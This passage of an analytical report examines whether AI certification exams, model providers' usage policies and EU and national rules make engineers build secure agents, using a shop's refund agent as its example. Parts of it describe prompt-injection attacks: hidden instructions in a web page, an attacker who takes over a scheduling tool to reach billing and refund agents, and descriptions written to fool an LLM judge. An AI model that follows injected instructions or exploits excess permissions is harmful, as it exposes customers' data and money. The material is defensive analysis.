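| NVIDIA Agentic AI Professional | 60–70 questions, 120 minutes | $200 | 2 years | 10% |
| Claude Developer, Foundations | 53 questions, 120 minutes | $125 | 1 year | 8.1% |
| Claude Architect, Foundations | 60 questions, 120 minutes | $125 | 1 year | None |
| Claude Architect, Professional | 120 minutes | $175 | 1 year | 14% |
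| AWS Generative AI Developer, Professional | 75 questions (65 scored), 180 minutes | $300 | 3 years | 20% |

Anthropic also has a $99 exam for people who use its Claude models in everyday work. The Anthropic and AWS exams consist of multiple-choice questions, some with more than one right answer.

The weights for the Claude and AWS exams both come from Tutorials Dojo, a company that prepares candidates, so they could contain copying errors. The 8.1% is from its *CCDV-F Claude Certified Developer Foundations Study Guide*.

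NVIDIA's published exam weights contain mistakes. They add up to 98% on its web page and 92% in its September 2025 study guide. The web page lists deployment at 13% and monitoring at 5%, while the study guide lists them at 5% and 7%. Taking the higher figure for each brings the total to exactly 100%, so each document probably has one misprint. Both documents list safety, ethics and compliance at 5% and human oversight at 5%.

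### What the domain titles hide

A domain's title doesn't reliably show how much security it covers. The Claude architect foundations exam has no domain named for safety, yet one of its scenarios is a support agent that looks up orders and pays refunds. In a sample question, the agent sometimes skips confirming the customer's identity. The right answer is to have software block refunds until that step is complete, because an instruction in the prompt will sometimes fail. According to CloudThat, a training company, the exam also covers when to use a hook (code that can intercept a tool call) instead of a prompt instruction. Amira got this wrong when she relied on an instruction to keep her agent within its task.

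The exam spreads such material across domains named for architecture (27% of the exam), tools (18%) and reliability (15%). Two of the seven architecture tasks concern rules that software enforces, one of the five tool tasks concerns limiting which tools each agent gets, and two of the six reliability tasks concern handing decisions to people. If the tasks within a domain count equally, these five tasks make up about 16% of the exam (27% × 2/7 + 18% × 1/5 + 15% × 2/6).

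NVIDIA also lists safety tasks in other domains, including adding NeMo Guardrails, its own guardrail software, and tracking logs, errors and anomalies. Counted in the same way, these two tasks add nearly 3 percentage points to the 10%. But some of the work listed under the safety title, such as reducing bias and complying with licensing standards, wouldn't protect the shop's orders. Neither prompt injection nor least privilege appears by name in the guide's 53 tasks, although "system security" could cover both.

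AWS's 20% is similarly mixed. *3.3 Domain 3*, a study site's notes on the exam, divides the domain into 15 skills: five on controlling inputs and outputs, three on data security and privacy, four on governance and three on responsible AI. If the skills count equally, the eight on inputs, outputs and data make up about 11% of the exam. Ranking the exams by their titles would therefore put AWS first and the Claude architect foundations exam last, but ranking them by a count of tasks might reverse the order. These counts are rough because they depend on judging which tasks belong, and nobody outside the companies knows how many questions each task gets.

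Evaluation, testing and debugging together account for only 2.6% of the Claude developer exam. That is one or two questions if the exam has 53, the number given by JR Academy, which prepares candidates. Yet most of the builders interviewed by Lyu and colleagues struggled with evaluation. In the professional architect exam, evaluation, testing and optimisation account for 16%, according to Tutorials Dojo.

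Candidates may learn more from preparing for an exam than the exam measures. Anthropic's preparation course, *Claude Certified Developer*, includes building sets of tests, protecting an application against prompt injection, and adding human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

### Passing without the security questions

AWS candidates only need to pass the exam as a whole, so good answers in one section can make up for bad ones in another. AWS calls this a compensatory model. Anthropic also sets a single pass mark, 720 on a scale from 100 to 1,000. Both companies adjust scores for the difficulty of each exam version, so their pass marks don't convert directly into a percentage of right answers.

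Suppose a pass takes about 75% on the AWS exam and 72% on the Claude developer exam. An AWS candidate who got all 13 questions in the safety domain wrong would need 49 of the other 52 (94%) to pass. A Claude candidate who got all four security questions wrong would need 39 of the other 49 (80%). A capable engineer who knew nothing about security would probably fail the AWS exam but might well pass the Claude exam.

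Anthropic gives candidates their percentage score for each section, and an employer could ask to see these scores. But a score based on four questions is a weak measure of security knowledge. An engineer who could answer half of all possible security questions would have a 31% chance of getting at least three of the four right. One who could answer 80% of them would have an 18% chance of getting two or fewer right.

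### Recognising the right answer

People can get multiple-choice questions right by recognising an answer they might never have thought of themselves. *I Scored a Perfect 996 on Anthropic’s Claude Certified Architect Professional Exam*, a candidate's account, describes a recurring scenario in which an agent has more capability than it needs and something goes wrong. The right answer is almost always to remove the excess capability, and any option that removes human oversight to save time is wrong.

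This is only one candidate's impression, and the pattern is good advice for building agents. But someone like Amira could learn it, choose the right answers in the exam and still leave a working system with more permissions than it needs.

Good questions can reduce this problem. JR Academy warns that candidates often treat prompt injection as theory, while the developer exam asks them to choose a defence. It reports that one official sample question involves an agent summarising a web page that contains hidden instructions. Choosing between plausible defences takes more understanding than defining the attack, but less than noticing the danger in a project brief that doesn't mention it.

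AWS assesses knowledge and practice separately. Alongside the exam, it launched a smaller credential, AWS Agentic AI Demonstrated, which has candidates work in a live AWS environment. This is much closer than the exam to the building task an employer would want. However, the three abilities AWS lists are implementing AI solutions, troubleshooting them, and deploying and managing them. If the marking covers only those, an engineer could pass with an agent that works well but has far too much access.

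### Leaked questions and old answers

Anthropic's *Certification policies* forbid candidates to discuss the questions, even in study groups, and warn of legal action over serious cases such as organised cheating. The ban must be hard to enforce among colleagues. According to CloudThat, each architect foundations exam uses four scenarios out of six, so any two candidates have at least two in common. If the questions for a scenario stay the same, a colleague's memory could help with half of the exam. AWS tries out 10 unscored questions in each exam for future use, which should help it replace leaked questions.

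Exams about agents also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect*, a set of answers for early candidates, gave a price of $99, allowed one attempt and said that a pass wouldn't affect a firm's standing as a partner. Anthropic changed all three within about four months of launching the exam in March 2026. Exam content changes too. AWS is replacing its machine learning engineer exam with one that also covers generative AI, and NVIDIA's study guide came out three months before OWASP's list of risks for agents.

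A short validity period helps with this, and Anthropic's is the shortest of the three. But the renewal test is open-book and holders can repeat it until they pass, so it does more to remind people of changes than to check what they know. The name of a setting in one company's software may be useless next year, but some knowledge lasts much longer than any certificate. Ben's read-only account, for example, would have been good practice twenty years ago.

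### Why companies sell them and employers want them

Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (2026) describes certification as "validated capability". The better guide for an employer is the company's policies, where it tells candidates that a certificate "isn't a guarantee of your skills".

Exam fees are probably not Anthropic's main motive. Ten large firms, including Accenture, PwC and Deloitte, have together committed to about 200,000 certifications. At $125 each, less the 50% discount for larger partners, these would bring in about $12.5 million, whereas Anthropic announced a $100 million investment when it launched its partner network. Anthropic has more to gain from consultants who know Claude well and build their clients' systems on it.

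The consultancies also want their staff to pass, because a firm needs 1,000 certified staff, along with enough customers and public endorsements, to reach the top tier of the network. A demanding exam would therefore slow down both Anthropic and its partners. That doesn't prove the exams are easy, but retakes make them easier to pass. Candidates may take an exam up to four times in 12 months, with waits of 14, 30 and 90 days between attempts. Someone with an independent 40% chance each time would have an 87% chance of passing within the year (1 − 0.6⁴). That person would get the same badge as someone who passed easily on the first attempt.

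Supervision and identity checks make it likely that candidates answered the exam questions without help, which a line on a CV or a certificate of attendance can't show. But the exams are less realistic because engineers at work can look things up and use AI assistants, and Anthropic bans both during the exam.

A common vocabulary is also useful. The independent developers interviewed in China rarely thought of prompt injection, and studying for an exam would at least teach developers like them what the risk is called. But they can't take Anthropic's exams, because the company admits only people from partner organisations. Its certificates mostly go to consultants, who may already have colleagues they can ask.

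Because employers want certified staff, the exams considerably influence what people study. By July 2026, more than 36,000 consultants at over 1,300 organisations held Claude certificates. If Anthropic doubled the weight of security in the developer exam, many candidates would presumably spend more time on it. This change might be one of the easiest ways to get thousands of engineers to learn about least privilege, although it wouldn't ensure that they apply it.

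### Certificates for people who oversee agents

Security certificates cover these risks at greater length, but most of their holders don't build agents. CompTIA, which sells IT training and certification, offers SecAI+ to cybersecurity staff who protect AI systems or use AI in their own work. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security managers, offers the Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certificate.

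Destination Certification's *AAISM Domain 3 Explained* describes AAISM as a governance certification, but 38% of the exam concerns AI technologies and controls, including the design of secure AI architectures. Holders should therefore know more about the technical side than the certificate's name suggests. Many candidates already have general security qualifications and prepare mainly for questions about governance and risk.

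An AAISM holder would more likely set the rules for the refund agent or review it than write its code. A reviewer could still prevent Amira's mistake by asking for a list of what each account can do. That would be little help to an independent developer who has no reviewer, or to a firm whose reviewers see an agent only after launch.

### Certifying a person, an organisation or a product

A shop comparing suppliers will also come across certificates and audit reports that have nothing to do with any individual's skill.

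| What the assessor examines | Examples | What it could show about the refund agent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The exams above, SecAI+, AAISM | Its engineer knew the right answers on the day of the exam | What the engineer then built |
| An organisation | ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 | The shop has procedures for AI risks or customer data | One agent that slipped past those procedures |
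| A product | AIUC-1 | The agent resisted a set of test attacks | Tools and permissions added after the tests |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work. The auditor may look at a few AI systems as examples, but the certificate covers the company's management system, not individual AI systems.

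Strictly speaking, SOC 2 is an accountant's report, not a certificate. It covers an organisation's controls over security and, if the organisation chooses, over related matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, so a buyer should ask which type a supplier has.

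AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for them. It comes closest to what the shop wants to know because it includes tests of how the agent behaves. The results apply to the agent as it was when tested, and a new model, tool or account can make them out of date.

All three kinds of assurance can be accurate while the resulting system is unsafe. Suppose a shop whose good procedures earned it ISO/IEC 42001 certification buys an agent that has passed AIUC-1's tests. It hires Amira, who holds an AWS certificate, to connect the agent to the order database. If she uses the administrator's account, the agent can delete every order. None of the three assurances covers the connection she made, so someone still has to inspect it.

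### Do certificate holders build safer agents?

No published study seems to compare agents built by people with and without these certificates. The closest evidence is Jost and colleagues' finding that freelancers with security experience did no better than others, but this is weak evidence about any particular exam.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified engineers would probably make the certificates look more effective than they are. AWS recommends at least two years of experience building applications and a year of hands-on work with generative AI, and NVIDIA asks on its web page for one to two years in AI roles. Large employers may also choose their better staff for certification, or give certified staff more time and support. Certified engineers could then build safer agents even if the exam taught them nothing and measured nothing useful. An exam that only identified good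 engineers would still be useful for hiring, but an employer using it for training needs to know whether preparing for it makes engineers better.

AWS is well placed to produce some of the missing evidence because it runs both a written exam and a practical assessment. At very little extra cost, it could add a hidden security check to the practical assessment, such as whether the candidate's agent can delete records it only needs to read, and publish how well exam scores predict the result.

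To study whether its exam scores predict the security of candidates' agents, AWS would need to include people who failed. Suppose scores and security correlate at 0.5 among all candidates, and the top half pass. Among those who passed, the correlation would be only about 0.33, because their scores vary less. A study of certificate holders alone could therefore make the exam look much less useful than it is.

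## Do model providers' usage policies reach these engineers?

Few engineers have to pass an exam before they build an agent, but anyone who rents a model has to accept its provider's usage policy. If these policies required sound engineering, and providers could tell when customers didn't comply, the policies could influence far more people than courses and certificates do.

On paper, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to almost everyone who builds on or uses its Claude models, including developers with their own accounts, customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers, and people who use products built on Claude. If the refund agent runs on Claude, a customer who emails it counts as a user with duties to Anthropic. A fraudster who forges a manager's approval is breaking Anthropic's rule against fraud, probably without knowing the rule exists.

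### What the policies require

Some of Anthropic's rules apply to every use. They forbid fraud, breaking into computer systems, and convincing people that they are dealing with a human when they aren't. The refund agent therefore shouldn't sign its replies "Sarah from customer service" if customers would take Sarah for a person.

Stricter rules cover uses that could affect someone's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood or access to essential services. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or takes effect as a decision. The business must also tell the person concerned that it used AI. The rules apply to areas including legal and medical advice, investments, taxes, credit and insurance. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, also lists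 housing, employment, education and public benefits, and dates this version of the policy to 12 November 2026.

An ordinary refund doesn't fall into any of these areas, but the refund agent could easily do something that does, and an engineer who searched the policy for the word "refund" wouldn't find this out. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle asks whether the law entitles them to their money back. The policy's legal category includes advising an individual on their legal rights, so, read literally, the policy requires someone qualified to check the answer before the agent sends it. If the shop lets customers pay in instalments, an agent that sets their credit limits needs the same kind of review.

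Telling the agent to refuse legal questions may not be enough when a request involves several rules, such as an email asking for both a refund and a legal opinion. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, gave chatbots the rules of 30 invented companies. Five models mishandled 2% to 4% of requests that involved one rule, but 16% to 49% of requests that involved several. Withholding something the rules allowed and giving something they prohibited both counted as errors.

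One of Anthropic's requirements does specify a design. When a model controls equipment that could hurt people, the equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on things like speed and force, whatever the model outputs. Ben's capped refund tool follows the same principle. But the requirement covers only physical actions, not payments or databases, so Amira's use of an administrator's account doesn't breach it.

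OpenAI's rules were vaguer. The policy it published in October 2025 banned automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" (OpenAI, 2025). The areas included housing, employment, credit and financial activities. Refunding £40 is a financial activity, but hardly a high-stakes decision. An engineer whose agent could refund £4,000 would have had to guess whether the ban applied.

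Most of the advice that would protect the shop is in the providers' guides, not their usage policies. For example, OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool by risk, but an engineer can generally ignore a guide without breaking the usage policy. Anthropic's policy has guidelines on agents, though in May 2026 they added little. According to ConductAtlas, the clause required agents to comply with the rest of the policy and referred readers to a help article for examples.

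The binding rules also change. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. A lender whose staff use an internal tool to decide on loans may therefore have to add a qualified reviewer, even though its engineer hasn't changed the code. Anthropic emails customers when it updates the policy, but the email may go to whoever manages the account and not reach the engineer.

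### Three routes to a model

How much power a provider has over the refund agent depends on how the shop gets its model.

| Route | Who accepts the terms | Who can see a violation | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the provider | The shop | The provider, if it shows in what goes into or comes out of the model | The provider |
| Through a cloud platform | The shop, usually in its contract with the platform | The platform, the provider or both, depending on their arrangement | The platform, which controls the account, and perhaps the provider |
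| Downloaded weights on the shop's own server | Whoever downloads the model, if its licence has conditions | The shop, or an outsider who notices | Only the shop |

On the direct route, Anthropic can warn a customer, slow down or limit its access, or suspend or close its account. A warning is probably the most useful for a careless engineer because it gives them a chance to fix the problem. Closing the account would stop the refund agent for everyone, including honest customers waiting for their money.

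When engineers use a model through a cloud platform, the model provider's rules still apply, but the engineers may read them in a copy hosted by the platform. Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its documentation. The copy is a printout dated 7 November 2025, so an engineer who relied on it could miss later changes.

Providers have little control over downloaded models. If the shop runs one on its own server, the model's developer cannot see the emails or refunds and has no access key to revoke. It could sue over a breach of the licence, but only if it found out. If someone retrains a model and publishes the new version without the original licence, the shop's engineer may never learn that the licence restricted the model's use.

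This gap affects a lot of people, since most professional developers in SlashData's survey who were adding AI to applications used open models. Some rent these models from a hosting company, which can set its own terms and close accounts. In November 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees reported that American firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese developers cannot enforce their usage policies on firms that run the models themselves, and the same is true for American developers when firms in China run their models.

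### What a provider can't see

Even when an engineer uses a provider's own interface, the provider sees only part of the application. Suppose Amira's agent uses Claude through Anthropic's interface. Anthropic's monitoring could detect a request for malicious software because the request is in the text. Amira's instructions look responsible because they tell the model to access only the order in question, but they don't show that her database account can delete every order.

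The provider has the same difficulty with human review. A model might recommend refusing someone a loan, and the lender's software would then show the recommendation to an employee. Anthropic has no direct way to know whether the employee considered it carefully or accepted it without reading it. Monitoring is therefore much better at enforcing rules about what a model writes than rules about how engineers build and supervise an application.

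A careful engineer could also be mistaken for an attacker. Testing the refund agent properly means sending it hundreds of forged approvals and hidden instructions. Anthropic's policy allows security testing on a customer's own systems, but that exemption appears in the section on computer intrusion. A separate section forbids bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products without permission, and gives prompt injection as an example. Testing the shop's refund rules is probably fine, since those guardrails are the shop's, not Anthropic's. But a cautious engineer might hesitate, and a clear exemption for testing one's own agent would remove the doubt.

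### What researchers found in the GPT Store

The best measurements of compliance are of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up by writing instructions, uploading files and sometimes connecting outside services. OpenAI uses both automated and human review before listing them in its GPT Store.

*GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched the whole store. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) questioned GPTs in three sensitive areas, and *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) examined medical GPTs. Their results differ greatly, mainly because they counted different things.

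| Study | GPTs examined | What counted as a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 found with general searches | The GPT advertises a forbidden purpose | 0.27% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 found with words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" | At least one of five answers breaks the policy | 58.7% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 1,500 medical GPTs | The name, description or suggested questions score above a risk threshold | 49.8% |
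| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 170 medical GPTs connected to outside services | No accessible privacy policy | 57.1% |

Most of these builders are closer to the no-code users described earlier than to the refund agent's engineer. Fewer than 3% of GPTs in the GPTracker collection connected to outside services. The last row of the table therefore covers the builders who most resemble downstream engineers.

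### How each study could be wrong

Shen and colleagues searched the store every two weeks from March to October 2024, using the 10,000 most common English words. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested questions from 0 to 1 against 11 forbidden purposes, such as fraud and malware. Two researchers then read the 3,166 GPTs that scored above 0.7 and counted only the 2,051 that both considered misused.

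The count is probably too low. In a test sample, the 0.7 threshold caught 83% of the misused GPTs, but that sample included only GPTs that had scored at least 0.5. Nobody checked how many misused GPTs scored below 0.5. A builder can also write a harmless description for a harmful GPT. In separate domain scans, Shen and colleagues found 446 GPTs that displayed addresses flagged as malicious, some of which posed as legitimate services such as trading platforms. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can manipulate language models that act as judges, so a builder might write a description to fool the scorer.

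Rodriguez and colleagues instead tested behaviour, using GPT-4o to write five direct requests for each GPT, such as asking for a finished essay, and to judge the answers. The violation rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

To check the judge, GPT-4o, a researcher labelled 40 answers, and GPT-4o's labels matched the researcher's on 39. A GPT failed if the judge flagged even one of its five answers, so a judge that wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers would fail about 12% of compliant GPTs (1 − 0.975⁵). The low total for cybersecurity GPTs suggests that the judge did better than this, at least on those. But 40 answers are too few to establish the error rate precisely, and it could be as high as 13% per answer.

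The policy was sometimes too vague to apply consistently. When requests used role-play or stories, three of the researchers agreed on violations only slightly more often than chance (a score of 0.126, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers left these requests out of the main study. If three people who had written detailed guidelines couldn't agree, an engineer reading the original policy would probably struggle too.

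The 49.8% figure for medical GPTs is the least convincing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each GPT's public description for risk, and a statistical method split the scores into two groups at 0.45. That method will split any set of scores in two, so 0.45 isn't necessarily where OpenAI would draw the line. Human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the results. But OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed tailored medical advice with "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and a description may not mention whether one is involved.

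### The privacy policies that went missing

The figure on privacy policies is easier to interpret because it needs less judgement. A GPT can use "Actions" to send information to an outside service, such as one that books appointments. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, explain that OpenAI won't publish a GPT with Actions unless its builder declares a privacy policy. The rule is binding, software can check it, and the penalty for breaking it is obvious.

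Even so, only 73 of the 170 medical GPTs with Actions had an accessible policy in January 2026. Another 35 listed a web address that didn't lead to one: 13 were broken links, 11 belonged to disabled services, 8 led to an official website and 3 couldn't be found. The remaining 62 listed no address. It's unclear how these got past OpenAI's requirement, and some may have met it in a way the researchers couldn't see.

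Even when a policy existed, it was often uninformative. Ogundoyin and colleagues extracted the text of 38 policies, and nearly 70% scored below their threshold for covering matters such as data sharing and users' rights. The problem extends beyond medicine. *An In Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what data they collected.

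OpenAI's check seems to have made builders supply a link without making them explain what they do with people's data. The shop's engineer could pass a similar check in a minute by pasting the shop's home page address.

### Careless builders and malicious ones

None of these figures cleanly separates people who don't know how to comply from people who don't want to. The GPTracker collection clearly includes some who don't want to. One builder made 97 GPTs in four hours, all meant to help users get past software that detects AI writing. Five others made new misused GPTs after OpenAI removed their old ones. Better training in safe engineering wouldn't have changed these six builders' minds. But 92% of the builders made only one misused GPT, and some of them may never have read the rules.

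Builders weren't really responsible for many of the violations that Rodriguez and colleagues found. When the researchers put the same requests to OpenAI's own GPT-4, it also failed for 348 (91%) of the 382 failing GPTs that they could compare. One popular GPT, meant for searching and summarising documents, would also write a university essay on request, as ordinary ChatGPT did at the time. Its builder's only mistake was not forbidding this. Both of the models compared are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

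The dead privacy links are probably the closest measure of carelessness, since a malicious builder could easily link to a plausible policy. But some of the links may have worked when OpenAI approved the GPTs and broken later.

The total number of accounts a provider suspends wouldn't show whether its policies reach these engineers either, because most of the suspended accounts could belong to spammers and criminals. Separate figures for business customers would help, especially how many the provider warned about a missing safeguard, how many then fixed the problem, and how many successfully appealed.

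### Do policies change conduct or assign blame?

The argument that policies change conduct relies mostly on account controls, which work even on people who haven't read the rules. AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS Changes 2025* reports that in January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that were posing as its official coding client. Many unofficial tools stopped working, whether or not their makers knew the terms. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 (73%) were gone two weeks later.

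Contracts can also influence people who never write code. The law firm Baker Donelson's alert *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains what the 2025 changes mean for organisations and suggests next steps. Some of the IBM developers considered legal compliance when ranking risks. An engineer who wants a qualified person to review an agent's advice will find it easier to persuade a manager if the provider's contract requires the review.

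The policies do protect the companies that write them. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes OpenAI's disclaimer about legal advice as one way AI companies shift liability to others. A rule will still be useful to the provider in court even if few engineers read it, as the interviews in China suggest, and the provider can't check whether they follow it.

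Enforcement has also depended heavily on outsiders. The GPTs that Shen and colleagues reported had openly advertised forbidden purposes, yet OpenAI had let them through its own review. When Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI about their findings, it asked them to report each GPT on a public form, which was impractical for so many. Two weeks later, seven of them were gone. OpenAI may have done less about these GPTs than about those Shen's team reported because the violations were less blatant, and because removing every GPT that writes essays would make little sense while ChatGPT wrote them too.

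Cost doesn't explain the gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 testing 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each. At that price, OpenAI could have tested every GPT in the GPTracker collection for just under $10,000. It would also have had to pay people to review the GPTs that failed, at roughly $1.25 each for five minutes' work.

Both arguments are right, but about different rules. Policies probably change engineers' behavior when a provider can check compliance automatically and withhold access. The rules that matter most for the refund agent are harder to check because they concern permissions and human review, so for now they mostly determine who is to blame when something goes wrong.

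Providers could check more than they do. Anthropic already lets customers working on cybersecurity or life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A provider could similarly ask any business whose agent moves money what limits the payments and who approves large ones. The missing privacy policies suggest that many customers would answer the questions without changing anything, so the provider would also have to test some of their agents, with permission, to see whether the limits worked.

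## Do laws and public standards require competence?

A government could give inspectors the power to ask what an engineer's database account can do, which a model provider can't see. The broadest legal duty so far is in the European Union, where organisations that build or use AI must support their staff's AI literacy, though nobody has to reach a particular standard. Governments have also published much more specific advice for people who deploy agents, but most of it is voluntary.

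### Who must be trained, and to what level

The EU's AI Act applies to "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems. A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its work. A shop that builds and uses its own refund agent is both, even if another company supplies the model.

Article 4 of the Act has covered both groups since February 2025. It originally required them to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, according to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened that requirement. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*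 (2026).

EU lawmakers argued that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. They referred to data on that burden but gave none. Even the old wording wasn't a useful test of skill, because the Act never defined a sufficient level.

The definition of AI literacy is also very general. *AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes it as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An engineer could arguably meet this definition by knowing that an agent might pay the wrong person, without knowing how to restrict the agent's account.

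The duty covers staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on the organisation's behalf. Burges Salmon's *AI literacy* explains that this can include contractors, and that the duty reaches organisations outside the EU. At the shop, it would cover the engineer, a consultant who helped build the agent and the staff who approve large refunds. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), the Commission considers literacy more important for people who supervise AI, because they can't provide real oversight of a system they don't understand. Technical experts may need training too, for example on legal risks.

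Employers don't have to test what people know. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* adds that nobody needs a formal certificate, but businesses should keep records of their training. These explanations concern the old wording, and the amendment is unlikely to have made the duty stricter. Training must still take account of what people already know and the context in which they use AI. A chatbot video shown to the whole company might not be enough for an engineer who connects agents to payment systems.

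Read literally, Article 4 doesn't require people who work alone to learn anything, because it concerns staff and others acting for an organisation. That reading leaves out engineers like the independent developers interviewed in China, who rarely thought of prompt injection.

### Competent people to oversee high-risk systems

The Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment and in assessing people's creditworthiness. In the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that those people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

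Handling ordinary refunds wouldn't make the shop's agent high-risk. If the agent also judged whether customers could afford to pay in instalments, it probably would be high-risk. The shop would then need someone who understood credit decisions and could overrule the agent. But this duty concerns the person overseeing the agent, who may not know what permissions the engineer gave it.

The duty also does not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Most systems already in use by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender could launch a credit agent in November 2027 and avoid the new duties by not changing its design. If its engineer later rebuilt the agent on a safer design, the lender would have to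 comply with all the new duties, which might discourage the improvement.

### What suppliers must tell the engineer

Even competent engineers need information about the model they build on. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required model providers to give documentation to firms that build on their models. The documentation must help those firms understand what the model can and can't do. It must at least cover the model's intended tasks, usage policy, training data and technical requirements for integration.

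Results of prompt injection tests aren't on that list, although the duty to explain a model's limitations could cover them. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, so many engineers who download a model have no legal right to this documentation.

The 2026 amendments added detail for high-risk systems. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give that company technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Companies that supply models or tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access they will give its provider. People who publish free, open-source tools are exempt, so the author of a free MCP server would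 not have to give the engineer any information or access. The exemption is reasonable for a volunteer, but it leaves the engineer to find out what the server can do.

### Who can enforce the duties

National authorities enforce Article 4, and their powers to do so start in August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The EU's AI Office supervises an application mainly when one company or corporate group developed both the application and its model. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a refund agent built on its own model, the AI Office would usually supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a shop that built one on OpenAI's model.

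The penalties differ too. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching any applicable provision. National authorities can impose similar fines for breaches of the high-risk duties, with a lower ceiling for small firms. But Article 4 is not on the list of breaches that carry these national fines, so the shop's penalty for neglecting training would depend on its country's own rules. OpenAI could face a large fine for failing to support AI literacy, while a downstream firm that did the same might get only a warning.

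### Advice written for people who deploy agents

Singapore published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), sets out the framework's four parts: organisations should limit an agent's powers before deploying it, make people accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May added case studies and advice on agents bought from other companies.

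IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework also accepts that people can't continuously supervise every agent at scale, so the shop's £50 threshold for staff approval would fit it well.

Six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US are more cautious in joint guidance announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A capped £40 refund may count as low-risk, but customers' names and addresses are harder to describe as non-sensitive.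 An engineer who followed the advice strictly might not build the refund agent at all.

One of the agencies' examples closely resembles the shop's agent. A company's support agent sorts customers' requests and looks up their accounts. The company connects another supplier's scheduling tool without properly checking the tool's privileges, and it checks the agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the tool can then use sensitive account functions, because the agent keeps relying on the old permission checks. From there, the attacker reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request and separating the agents would each have limited the damage.

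The guidance is much stronger on controls like these than on competence. It addresses the skills of the organisation as a whole in a one-line recommendation, "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy". Some of its advice for developers also concerns training models, such as teaching them with examples of attacks. An engineer who pays to use a finished model generally can't do this, so a checklist copied from the guidance would include items that the engineer's company couldn't complete.

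The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more specific about training. It calls for AI security training suited to each person's role, and for developers to learn secure coding and system design for AI. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary too, though a customer could require it in a contract.

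In the US, NIST has been adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and groups of agents. In early 2026, it also started an initiative on standards for agents. These documents concern what a system should do more than what its engineer should know. They are generally voluntary for private firms, but federal agencies must apply NIST's security controls to their own systems.

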